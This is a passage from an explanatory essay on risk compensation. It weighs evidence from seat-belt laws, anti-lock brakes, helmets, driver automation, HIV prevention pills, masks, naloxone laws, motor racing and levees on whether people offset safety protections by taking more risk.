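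A longer record provides more observations but also includes other changes. New laws, public campaigns and better technology may arrive at about the same time as the rules, and a study of one national series can't separate their effects from those of the rules. So it is not surprising that competent researchers disagreed about the 1960s rules. Their disagreement also means that this kind of evidence only weakly supports either a full offset or no offset.

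### Seat-belt laws as a better test

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers could compare a state that had just passed a law with others in the same year, a comparison Peltzman had lacked. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had adopted a general one by the late 1990s. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, including surveys in which observers counted how many people in front seats were wearing belts.

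People choose whether to wear a belt, and they may buckle up because the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can both be high in the same place without the belts causing any deaths. Cohen and Einav think this is probably why some earlier researchers found that higher belt use went with more deaths. Garbacz, for example, found little or no compensation in 1985 but got this result in several later papers.

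Cohen and Einav addressed this by using the laws as an instrument, meaning something that changes belt use but is otherwise unconnected with deaths. They first estimated how much each kind of law raised belt use. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised it by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, raised it by about 11 points. Cohen and Einav then estimated how deaths changed with the part of belt use that the laws explained. They also allowed for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in the same year.

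Here is what three versions of their analysis imply for a ten-point rise in belt use, in deaths per billion miles driven:

| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for national changes but not for differences between states | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Also allow for permanent differences between states | −0.27 | −0.01 (no clear change) |
| Also use the laws as an instrument | −0.52 | +0.07 (no clear change) |

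In the first row, belt use appears to increase deaths both inside and outside the car. When each state is compared with itself over time, belt use appears to reduce occupant deaths instead. Using the instrument roughly doubles that estimated benefit, partly because it corrects for errors in the belt-use figures that had made belts look less effective.

Like Peltzman, Cohen and Einav tested for risk compensation by looking at what happened to people outside the car. They found no statistically significant effect on these people, or on pedestrians alone. In a smaller set of data from 17 states, they also found no significant change in the number of accidents.

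The +0.07 could still reflect a small real increase, equivalent to about 13 extra deaths outside cars for every 100 occupants saved, with a margin of error extending to about 40. When Cohen and Einav related percentage changes in deaths to percentage changes in belt use, the estimate was slightly below zero. Their data are therefore compatible with a modest offset but not with a full one. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by 30% to 60% to cancel that, because only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with about 35,000 occupants.

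Belted drivers might also put themselves and their passengers at more risk, for example by going faster on motorways, where there are no pedestrians. The estimates for occupants already include any deaths this causes. Such deaths may explain part of the gap between Cohen and Einav's estimate and the government's, which was far higher, at 5,536 lives saved for the same rise in belt use. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to the government's method, which took belt use from drivers in fatal crashes and not from roadside surveys.

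Belt laws are an imperfect instrument for belt use because they may also affect deaths in other ways. A state may publicise road safety when it passes a belt law, and a primary law gives police a new reason to stop cars. Either could make people drive more carefully and so hide some compensation. Cohen and Einav found no sign that states passed laws in response to trends in deaths, and they argue that the politics of each state's legislature determined the timing. But they could not formally test whether the laws affected deaths only through belts.

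One of their own results favours Peltzman. When they measured percentage changes in the death rate, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. The increase disappeared when they measured changes in the rate itself, and they concluded that something other than compensation was responsible. Even if the increase was real, it would be much smaller than the benefit. The percentage version also showed about 6% fewer occupant deaths, so if those percentages applied to the whole country, a primary law would save roughly 2,100 occupants a year and lead to about 440 more deaths outside cars, offsetting about a fifth of the benefit.

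### What 22 more years of data show

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's main results and extended the data to 2019, adding years in which 21 states changed their secondary laws to primary ones. Anderson and colleagues also used a newer statistical method. The standard method partly compares states that have just passed a law with states that passed it earlier, which can distort the result if the law's effect changes over time.

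Primary seat-belt laws reduced occupant deaths by an estimated 5% to 9%. The estimated effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. Death rates in the adopting states showed no unusual trend before a primary law took effect, which makes it less likely that the states were already becoming safer for some other reason.

Occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and almost 9% lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually offset the protection by taking more risk, the benefit should have shrunk over time rather than grown.

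Anderson and colleagues found no effect on deaths outside cars in their main estimates, though some alternative versions did show harm. When they weighted states by population, changing a secondary law to a primary one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. When they measured percentage changes, as Cohen and Einav had done, they also found an increase after primary laws in the years up to 1997, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added the later years. These results are the study's best evidence for compensation, but they are scattered, and the main estimates give no reason to think that drivers cancelled most of the benefit.

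This evidence is stronger than any from studies of the 1960s rules, but it answers a narrower question. Cohen and Einav, and Anderson and colleagues, measured what happened when people started to wear belts, not when carmakers fitted belts, padding and new steering columns. It would be odd if drivers compensated fully for a steering column they never notice and hardly at all for a belt, but the belt-law studies don't rule that out.

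### Counting lives saved by each device

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, has published a much larger estimate of their benefits. Its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. The count covers the original rules and newer equipment such as airbags and electronic stability control.

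*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) assessed the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards by combining evaluations of individual safety devices, each carried out after the device was in use, rather than by projecting a national death rate. It compared the value of the lives saved and the injuries and damage prevented with the cost of the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it. It put the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion, both in 2019 dollars.

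This approach avoids the instability of Peltzman's equations but can miss the behaviour he was looking for. Suppose 100 people die in cars with equipment that halves the chance of dying in a crash. Without the equipment, 200 would have died in the same crashes, so an analyst would count 100 lives saved. But if the equipment had led drivers to have 20% more crashes, only 167 people would have died without it, and the true number of lives saved would be 67. An evaluation of how well people survive crashes can't detect the extra crashes. Evaluations of devices that prevent crashes can pick up a driver's response if they count the crashes that still happen.

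The NHTSA total is therefore probably too high if drivers compensated. In the example, though, crashes would have to double to cancel the saving, and the belt-law studies found no increase close to that. If compensation offset a fifth of the total, nearly 700,000 lives would still have been saved.

Simons and colleagues also tried to separate equipment that the rules required from equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. This addresses Peltzman's point about buyers who would have demanded safer cars anyway. They credited the rules with 63% of the net benefits and voluntary adoption with the rest. The split depends on judging what carmakers would have done without the rules, but it is more informative than a single national trend, in which voluntary improvements are hard to see. They also note that belt use rose sharply over the period, so belts fitted since the 1960s now protect many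 more people, a benefit that a study ending in the early 1970s could not have found.

### Peltzman on wearing a seat belt

In his interview with Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman says he asked a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the equipment, and the assistant could find no benefit from the rules. After that, he says, they investigated further and found that drivers had responded. He recalls that the number of driver deaths did not change, but his 1975 figures suggested that the rules had saved some occupants and led to more pedestrian deaths.

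Peltzman still expects some offsetting behaviour after any regulation, because a rule stops people from doing what they want without removing their reason for wanting it. But he calls it "ridiculous" that people thought he opposed seat belts, and says he never advised anyone not to wear one. This is consistent with his theory, since a driver who wears a belt and drives no differently gets its full benefit.

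## Which protections make people take more risk, and which do not?

Peltzman expects people to respond to any safety rule by taking more risk, yet drivers who started wearing seat belts seem to have taken little or no extra risk. In studies of anti-lock brakes, helmets, HIV-prevention pills, face masks and several other protections, the extra risk people took offset anywhere from none to all of the safety benefit. The results vary partly because the protections differ and partly because of how the researchers chose whom to compare.

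### Comparing people who chose the protection

The simplest method is to compare drivers who own a safety device with drivers who don't, but the two groups may already have differed before some of them bought it. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and have a 3% chance of crashing each year, while the other half have a 6% chance. If 60% of the careful drivers and 30% of the others buy a device that has no effect, drivers with the device will crash at a rate of 4.0% and drivers without it at 4.9%, so the device will appear to prevent nearly a fifth of crashes. The same bias can hide compensation, because a device that makes its owners drive worse may still look harmless. If reckless drivers were more likely to buy the device, the bias would run the other way and could be mistaken for compensation.

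Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to remove this bias by studying individual drivers instead of national or state totals. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official records of their accidents from 1992 to 1996. Airbags were not yet compulsory, and 271 of the drivers switched from a car without one to a car with one during those years. Drivers gained anti-lock brakes in another 270 switches. These brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the car doesn't skid and the driver can still steer.

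Winston and colleagues' model estimates the decision to buy and the chance of an accident together, and allows for unmeasured traits that affect both. Their instruments were insurance discounts for the equipment and whether the driver had owned another car with it, whereas Cohen and Einav used belt laws. Married drivers and drivers with some college education were more likely to buy airbags, but drivers whom insurers would regard as careless were not. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

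That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which included no data on how fast anyone drove. Their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury or worse by 20%, with a margin of error running roughly from a 69% cut to a 29% rise. They compared this with a government forecast of up to 40% and inferred that drivers had offset a good part of the benefit, about half on these figures. But elsewhere in the paper they give 40% as the forecast for deaths and 20% as the forecast for injuries, and compared with the injury forecast, their estimate shows no offset. Their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, far too few to tell these possibilities apart.

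The collision figures also fit poorly with risk compensation. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so drivers who take more risk because of it should have more collisions. The study estimated that airbag owners had slightly fewer, though the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. Past ownership is also a doubtful way to isolate the effect of buying an airbag, since someone who chose one before may simply be a careful person. The study gives better evidence that careful people buy safety equipment than that they then offset its benefit by driving less carefully.

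Selection affects the evidence on partial driving automation in the same way. These systems keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation. It could easily lead to risk compensation, because a driver with less to do may start looking at a phone.

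*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crash rates for vehicles with different equipment in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), where Cicchino works, Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. The figure was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, and 62% for those with partial automation.

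Partial automation appeared to prevent about a sixth of the crashes that remained. But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. Headlights may explain some of it, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones, which came in a premium package, and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark. Cicchino could not fairly compare rear-end crashes among BMWs, because the ones with partial automation also had better emergency braking. She found no significant effect on crashes in which a BMW drifted out of its lane.

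Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This doesn't show that drivers offset a safety benefit by taking more risk, because there may have been little benefit to begin with. Emergency braking already prevents up to half of rear-end crashes, and partial automation relies on similar sensors with the same weaknesses. Her data also didn't show whether drivers had the system switched on when they crashed. In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says partial automation can have a safety benefit but that he still worries about "risky behaviors and more distraction".

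Emergency braking has a much better record. It acts only when a crash is close, and IIHS reports that most drivers leave it on all the time because they hardly notice it. Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026) reports newer figures from an analysis of insurance claims by the institute's sister organisation. Mazdas with basic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those with the fullest set of features had 39% fewer. This is a company press release. The fullest sets also tend to include the latest version of each feature, so the number of features doesn't explain the whole gap. But drivers clearly did not cancel the benefit by taking more risk, unless buyers of the best-equipped Mazdas were already far more careful than other Mazda owners.

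A car without a driver avoids this kind of compensation, because nobody is driving who could start texting when the sensors improve. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymo taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. The company can still respond to better sensors by running more taxis in more places, which would increase exposure to crashes.

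### Letting chance decide

Assigning protection at random avoids the problem that careful people may be more likely to buy it. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich experiment in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. They were testing Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents.

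As predicted, anti-lock brakes did not reduce accidents. Drivers who had them had slightly more accidents than drivers with ordinary brakes who covered the same distance in similar conditions. Wilde's book *Target Risk* reports 747 accidents in total and says the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986 and identified six ways in which they compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. If the brakes would otherwise have prevented accidents, as tests had suggested, compensation offset about 100% of the benefit.

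Some of the missing benefit may have had nothing to do with risk-taking. *Target Risk* also reports that the cabs with anti-lock brakes had fewer accidents that were the cab driver's fault and more that were someone else's. American crash records show a similar pattern on wet roads, where cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less time to react, so some crashes replace others even if neither driver behaves differently. This explanation fits the Munich figures as well as carelessness does.

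Another taxi study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), provides more direct evidence that drivers respond to the brakes. It used video of 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Cabs with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely but didn't go any faster, perhaps because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. The closer following fits the study's hypothesis that drivers compensate for brakes more than for airbags. However, the brakes were not assigned to cabs at random, and a cab that stops sooner can follow a little more closely without being more likely to crash.

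The best evidence on how bicycle helmets affect behaviour comes from a controlled trial that promoted their use. *Risk Compensation* analysed 2,621 video recordings of 587 cyclists. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without them, while women rode at about 16 km/h either way. A 14% increase in speed means about 31% more energy in a crash. If serious head injuries rose in proportion to that energy, a helmet that halved them at a given speed would cut them by 35% at the higher speed, so the men's extra speed would offset about 31% of the benefit. *Risk Compensation* concluded that compensation was unlikely to cancel the protection. The true offset may be smaller, because cyclists in the trial chose when to wear a helmet, and men may be more likely to put one on for a fast ride.

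Comparing the same cyclists with and without a helmet separates the helmet's effect from differences between cyclists. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, people who normally wore a helmet rode faster with one than without, while people who didn't normally wear one rode no differently. The paper concludes that this gives some support for caution about helmet laws. But a law mostly affects people who don't already wear helmets, and those cyclists didn't speed up, though they might once they got used to a helmet. The result may also mean that habitual wearers slow down without a helmet rather than speed up with one.

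The wider research on whether helmets lead cyclists to take more risk is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, cites one study in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which cyclists who always wore helmets got into risky situations more often. It also cites a meta-analysis, a combined analysis of many studies, that found clear benefits for injuries and little evidence of harm. The injury result matters most for policy because it already includes any crashes caused by helmeted riders going faster. But careful people may be more likely to wear helmets, so the benefit could be somewhat smaller than it looks.

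### Trials in which people know they are protected

In a randomised drug trial, researchers usually don't tell participants whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. This helps isolate the drug's effect, but it makes compensation hard to detect because both groups have the same reason to think they are protected. To measure compensation, researchers have to tell people what they are taking.

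The PROUD trial in England (McCormack and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2016) tested pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, a pill that prevents HIV infection. It assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start the pills at once or after a year's delay. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, against 20 in the delayed group, a reduction of 86% after allowing for the time each man spent in the trial. That figure already includes the effect of any extra risk the men took. If PrEP makes each sexual contact 86% less likely to pass on HIV, men would need about seven times as many risky contacts to cancel the benefit.

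The pills give no protection against chlamydia or gonorrhoea, so a rise in these infections can be a sign of riskier sex. In PROUD, the two groups had similar rates of them, although some men on the pills seemed to take more risk. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for HIV Prevention on Sexual Risk Behavior* (Traeger and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found more sign of compensation. The odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher among men on the pills. The odds of any sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, though the margin of error just included no change. Condom use fell in most of the studies.

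Nearly all of those 17 studies were observational, which weakens the result. Men may start taking the pills because they expect to have riskier sex. Clinics also test men on PrEP often, so they find symptomless infections that would go unnoticed in other men. Both would make compensation look larger than it is. PROUD avoids the first problem because it randomized when men started, but with 544 men it could have missed a modest rise. Together, the studies are consistent with men taking some extra risk, which would offset a small part of the pills' protection against HIV. The main harm would be more infections other than HIV, including in partners who don't take the pills.

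*Give PrEP a chance* questions whether researchers should apply the idea of risk compensation to PrEP, a pill that makes HIV infection less likely. It distinguishes compensation from disinhibition, in which a person loses restraint, as a drunk person might. The distinction is useful, but dropping the idea of risk compensation would be a mistake. A man who stops using condoms because PrEP lowers his risk of HIV is making the same kind of tradeoff as Peltzman's driver, and he may be better off for it.

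Trials of male circumcision, which lowers men's risk of catching HIV, also found little or no compensation. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* notes that the intensive health education given to men in those trials may have limited it. The article also uses mathematical models to estimate how compensation would affect infections across the whole population. The effect would be small if only circumcised men and their partners took more risk. If everyone took more risk because circumcision had made HIV seem less dangerous, the benefit would shrink substantially. A trial that compares circumcised men with uncircumcised ones can't detect this wider change, because it would affect both groups.

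### Laboratory and street

During the covid-19 pandemic, officials worried that people in face masks would stop keeping their distance. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers on the question. It found that in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people chose to stand closer to someone who wore a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments, masks made no difference or people kept further away.

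Most of the laboratory experiments tested the same person with and without a mask, which rules out differences between people. But many participants only moved a slider on a screen to show how close they would stand to a cartoon figure, with no risk of infection. They could also guess what the experimenters were looking for. In the field experiments, people faced a real risk of infection, and in all but one they didn't know they were taking part. The field results seem a better guide to how people behave in public, so they deserve more weight, though there are only six of them.

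One laboratory experiment also measured how far apart people would normally stand if masks were not an issue. Participants stood at about that distance from a masked person and further away from an unmasked one. The mask therefore removed a precaution they would otherwise have taken, rather than drawing them closer than usual. This still counts as compensation, since people gave up some distance in response to a protection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* also found a shorter distance but judged the compensation to be at best partial.

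Masks did little to reduce other precautions. Most studies found that people touched their faces less when they wore masks, and none of the four studies of hand hygiene found that it got worse. Surveys tend to show that people who wear masks also keep their distance and wash their hands, but, as with careful buyers, this could be because cautious people do all three.

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker asked people to wear an eye tracker, a device that records where someone is looking, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. They presented the headgear purely as a way to hold the tracker. The helmet wearers scored significantly higher on laboratory tests of risk-taking and sensation seeking, although a helmet gave no protection in those tests. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind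 without people noticing. If so, this would not be risk compensation in the usual sense, because people were not taking more risk in exchange for protection. Many findings about unconscious cues have failed to replicate, so this one needs to be repeated before anyone bases policy on it.

### When everyone gets the protection at once

Some protections have not been tested in a trial, so researchers have to compare periods or places with different rules. Motor racing suits these comparisons best because officials record every race and crash and know what equipment each driver uses. Potter's *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found in *Automobile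 Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* that drivers took more risk as cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' is racin'"*, found more accidents after the series required head and neck restraints.

Racing results show that people will respond to protections they never feel in normal use, though we can't learn much from them about the size of the effect on ordinary roads, where extra speed is worth far less. Potter found a larger response when he looked only at changes in the chance of dying once a crash had happened. O'Neill and Williams expected drivers to ignore protections of this kind, such as airbags. But a racing driver knows how his car will behave in a crash and has seen colleagues die in less safe cars.

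The most bitter dispute is over laws on naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. American states have passed laws that make it easier for drug users, their friends and their families to get it. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) compared states before and after these laws. They found more opioid-related visits to emergency rooms and more opioid-related theft, with no fall in deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. They argue that risk compensation may play a part, because naloxone makes each use less likely to kill and so people may use more or stronger drugs. People saved by naloxone may also go on using.

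Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017) made the same kind of comparison in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, using deaths from 1999 to 2014, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that naloxone laws were associated with a 9% to 11% fall in opioid deaths and did not increase the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

The two results are hard to reconcile because so much else changed. Many states passed their laws in the few years around 2014, as illegally made fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, was spreading through the drug supply. It reached the Midwest and Northeast earlier than the West. If fentanyl arrived in a state around the same time as its naloxone law, the law would appear to raise deaths. A study that ends in 2014 avoids most of the fentanyl years but includes little time after the later laws took effect. Whether a state has a law is also a poor measure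 of how many people carry naloxone.

The emergency-room figures don't settle the question either. A rise in visits could mean that naloxone is saving lives, since people revived by a friend may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died at home. The net effect on deaths is what matters, and the studies disagree on whether the laws raise or lower them. Neither study gives an offset, because nobody knows how many deaths the laws would have prevented if drug users had not changed their behaviour. The evidence doesn't justify confidence that naloxone laws backfire, but it doesn't rule out some compensation among people who use opioids.

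It is also hard to tell whether mask rules lead people to take more risk. The review by Millest and colleagues includes ten studies that compared places or periods with and without mask rules. Five found that people left home more when a rule was in force, four found no change, and one found that they left home less. People might well feel safer in a shop if everyone else has to wear a mask. But governments often changed several rules at once, and people also go out more when infections fall.

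### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund, who gave a lecture reviewing this field in 2000, thought that people compensate for some safety measures and not for others. He rejected the claim that compensation cancels every safety law, but he also warned against assuming that behaviour will stay the same. In *Risky Business*, the published version, he proposed four conditions for telling the cases apart:

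- People know the measure is there.
- It affects them, for example by making them feel safer.
- They have a reason to change their behaviour.
- They are free to change it.

If any of the four is missing, Hedlund expects no compensation. The conditions don't predict how large the response will be when all four are present. Here is how some of the protections above score, leaving out the condition that the measure affects people, which is the hardest to judge from outside:

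| Protection | Do people know it is there? | Reason to take more risk | Freedom to take it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Barely notice it | Some | High | Rear-end crashes fell by up to half |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes | Faster trips | High, except in dense traffic | Followed more closely in Oslo; no fall in accidents in Munich |
| Safer Formula One cars | Yes | Winning | High | Casualties unchanged |
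| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Faster trips | High | Men 14% faster, women little changed |
| HIV pills in PROUD | Yes | Sex without condoms | High | No clear rise in other infections |

Evidence on emergency braking and anti-lock brakes supports the condition that people must know about the measure. The experiment with the helmet on the eye tracker is the clearest evidence against that condition, if the result is right, because the participants never thought of themselves as wearing protection. It also counts against the condition that the measure must affect people, since the helmet made no difference to the safety of anything they did. Potter's result is consistent with Hedlund's version of the first condition, which requires only that people know about a protection, but it counts against the stricter idea that drivers must feel its effects.

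The experiment with cyclists and their own helmets fits the condition that a protection must affect people before they take more risk. Those who rode no faster with a helmet also reported no change in how risky the ride felt. The researchers measured perceived risk separately from speed. Without a separate measurement, we could explain any case where people didn't take more risk by saying that the protection didn't affect them, and no result could show that we were wrong.

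Freedom to change behaviour is the easiest condition to check in advance. The Oslo drivers couldn't choose their speed in heavy traffic, but they could choose their distance from the car ahead, and the difference appeared in that distance. Controlling one kind of behaviour may therefore leave people free to compensate through another. Hedlund's example is ice hockey and American football, where some players required to wear protective equipment began to play more violently within the rules. Some sports then tightened the rules. With partial driving automation, the behaviour to watch is the driver's attention, which is much harder for others to control than speed.

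The pills in PROUD meet all four conditions, yet the trial found no clear compensation. This is probably because the men who joined were already having sex without condoms, so many had few precautions left to drop. Hedlund's conditions cover whether people have a reason and the freedom to take more risk, but not how much risk they already take. People who avoided sex without condoms because of HIV might respond more strongly, and would be the group to study next.

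Hedlund's conditions also struggle to explain why men cycled faster with helmets and women hardly did. Both knew they were wearing helmets and were free to pedal harder, so only their reasons or feelings can account for the difference. Perhaps women have less desire to go faster. But if the only evidence for that is that they didn't speed up, the explanation is circular, as it is when a target level of risk is said to change whenever the accident rate does. A survey before the trial, asking riders how fast they would like to go and what stops them, could have tested the condition.

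## Do levees bring more people and property into floodplains?

Gilbert White argued in 1945 that flood losses in the United States had kept rising while the government built more flood works, and that the works were partly to blame. Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*, trace the idea of the levee effect to him. A levee makes people feel safe, so they put more homes, farms and businesses behind it.

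Once a levee stops small floods, land that was too wet to build on stays dry for decades at a time. Builders put up houses that are easier to insure than before, and the roads, schools and shops that follow attract more residents. Over time, fewer people remember a flood or stay prepared for one. Auerswald and colleagues add that people see more need for a higher levee once the property behind it is worth more, so the process can repeat.

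Forgetting the flood risk only partly explains why people move behind levees. A buyer who knows how high the levee is may still choose a house behind it because the land floods less often than it used to. If levees attract people mainly by making land safer, warning them about the remaining risk won't keep many of them away.

### Which came first, the levee or the town?

Industry had already moved onto the Missouri River's floodplain at Kansas City when local business leaders began campaigning for flood protection. Floods in 1903, 1908 and 1943 strengthened their case, and Congress passed a flood control act in 1944. If Kansas City then grew faster than towns without levees, that alone would not show that the levees caused the growth, because earlier development may have led to the levees.

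The bias can also run the other way. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, a working paper by Ouazad and Kahn (2025), examines the levees that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936, which began large-scale federal levee building. It tracks census tracts (neighbourhood-sized areas) in 59 metropolitan areas from 1940 to 2010. The tracts that later got levees lay lower than others in the same city and tended to have cheaper houses and fewer people. If such places would have lagged behind even without levees, a simple comparison would understate how much levees attracted people and property.

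Researchers try to deal with both problems by comparing changes over time on protected and unprotected land, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose builders put up 40 houses a year on each of two similar pieces of land. After one gets a levee, they put up 90 a year there and 60 on the other. Construction on the protected land has risen by 125%, but some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since construction also rose on the land without a levee. Researchers would therefore attribute only the extra 30 houses a year to the levee, a 50% increase over the 60 expected without it.

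Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, used this method and found that new levees raised the rate of housing construction by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levee. In a second analysis, they found that levees still attracted new houses decades later, although the effect weakened over time. This is good evidence for White's argument, because the method removes any permanent difference between the places, such as how far they are from the city centre. But if officials built levees where they expected a boom, the estimated effect would include growth that would have happened without the levees.

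Comparing protected and unprotected areas can also overstate a levee's effect if the levee draws construction from one to the other. Suppose builders would have put up 60 houses a year on each side of a river, but a levee on one side leads them to build 12 of the other side's houses there instead. They now build 72 houses a year on the protected side and 48 on the other. Construction is 50% higher on the protected side, but the levee raised it there by only 20% and did not increase the town's total.

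Higher home values behind levees would give builders a reason to build there. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used repeat sales of the same homes to study levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. Homes behind the levees gained about 3% in value, while homes in nearby unprotected areas lost about 1%, which Bradt and Aldy attribute to the extra flood risk that levees impose on their neighbours. Whether building behind a levee increases exposure to floods depends on where the houses would otherwise have been built. A house that would have stood on a hill is now within reach of a flood, but one that would have stood on unprotected low ground is probably safer.

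A 50% rise in construction adds much less than 50% to the number of houses at first. A town of 2,000 houses that builds 40 a year will have 2,800 after twenty years. If a levee raises construction to 60 a year, the town will have 3,200, or 14% more. The number of houses would rise by the full 50% only on land that starts out empty, and the increase would be smaller if the levee's effect on construction weakened over time. A levee may cut the chance of a flood by far more than 14%, so total losses may fall even though there are more houses.

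### Other ways to find the levee's effect

In his University of Colorado doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, Longenecker (2019) used tax records of homes in American cities with levees, including Tulsa and Sacramento. He compared protected land with land outside the floodplain, before and after the levees were built. Levees were associated with a rise in the value of homes at risk of flooding. Using land outside the floodplain as the comparison avoids counting housing that merely shifted from one part of the floodplain to another. But higher ground differs from riverside land, and the two may grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to levees. The value at risk can also rise without new construction if buyers pay more for existing homes.

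The broadest American comparison, *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, covers thousands of levee systems. Ding, Lin and colleagues combined a national levee database with about 70 years of annual land-use maps and compared how fast the total urban area behind the levees expanded before and after each levee was built. After construction, urban expansion sped up by 62% on the protected floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties.

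If urban expansion on the protected land would otherwise have sped up as much as in its county, the levees made it about 26% faster (1.62/1.29). That is roughly half of Georgic and Klaiber's figure, but the number of houses can grow faster than urban area, because builders can add houses to land that is already urban. The 26% could be too low if levees also helped the rest of the county grow, for example by protecting its factories. It could be too high if officials built levees in the parts of each county that were about to grow. Adding all the sites together also gives large cities more weight than small towns.

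Results varied widely around the average. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the researchers' own account of the project, describes counties where urban growth slowed after a levee was built. There was also little expansion where the levee protected farmland or where buildings had already filled the floodplain. The effect tended to be stronger in the central and western United States.

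Ouazad and Kahn tried to make a fairer comparison by looking at tracts on either side of the edge of a protected area. Engineers typically draw that edge by extending the height of the levee's crest across the surrounding ground. Natural flood risk therefore changes only gradually across the line, but the land's official status changes at once, so buyers learn that land just inside the line has a levee and land just outside doesn't.

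House values rose behind the levees in every version of Ouazad and Kahn's analysis. In the simplest version, which compared tracts in the same county over time, values were about 15% higher in 1960 than they would otherwise have been, and the gain later shrank to about 9%. The population results are less clear. In the same version, protected tracts had more people and homes for about four decades after the 1936 act, but fewer by 2000 and 2010. In the comparisons along the edge, which Ouazad and Kahn prefer, protected tracts became denser throughout the period from 1950 to 2010.

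The edge comparison controls well for differences in location, but it covers the highest part of the protected land, where a levee makes the least difference. People there may respond differently from people on the low ground beside the river, where a failed levee would do the most harm.

Where there is no room to build, a levee raises prices and changes who lives there without adding anyone. Ouazad and Kahn found that protected tracts tended to have a larger share of Black residents than other tracts in 1940, but a smaller share by 2010. The property in reach of a flood can therefore become more valuable even if the population stays the same, which also fits Longenecker's result.

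### Does the effect still exist?

The effect Georgic and Klaiber found weakens as a levee gets older, as we would expect if people build on the best land first and then run out of it. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed after the late 1970s. They attribute this to laws that limited building on floodplains.

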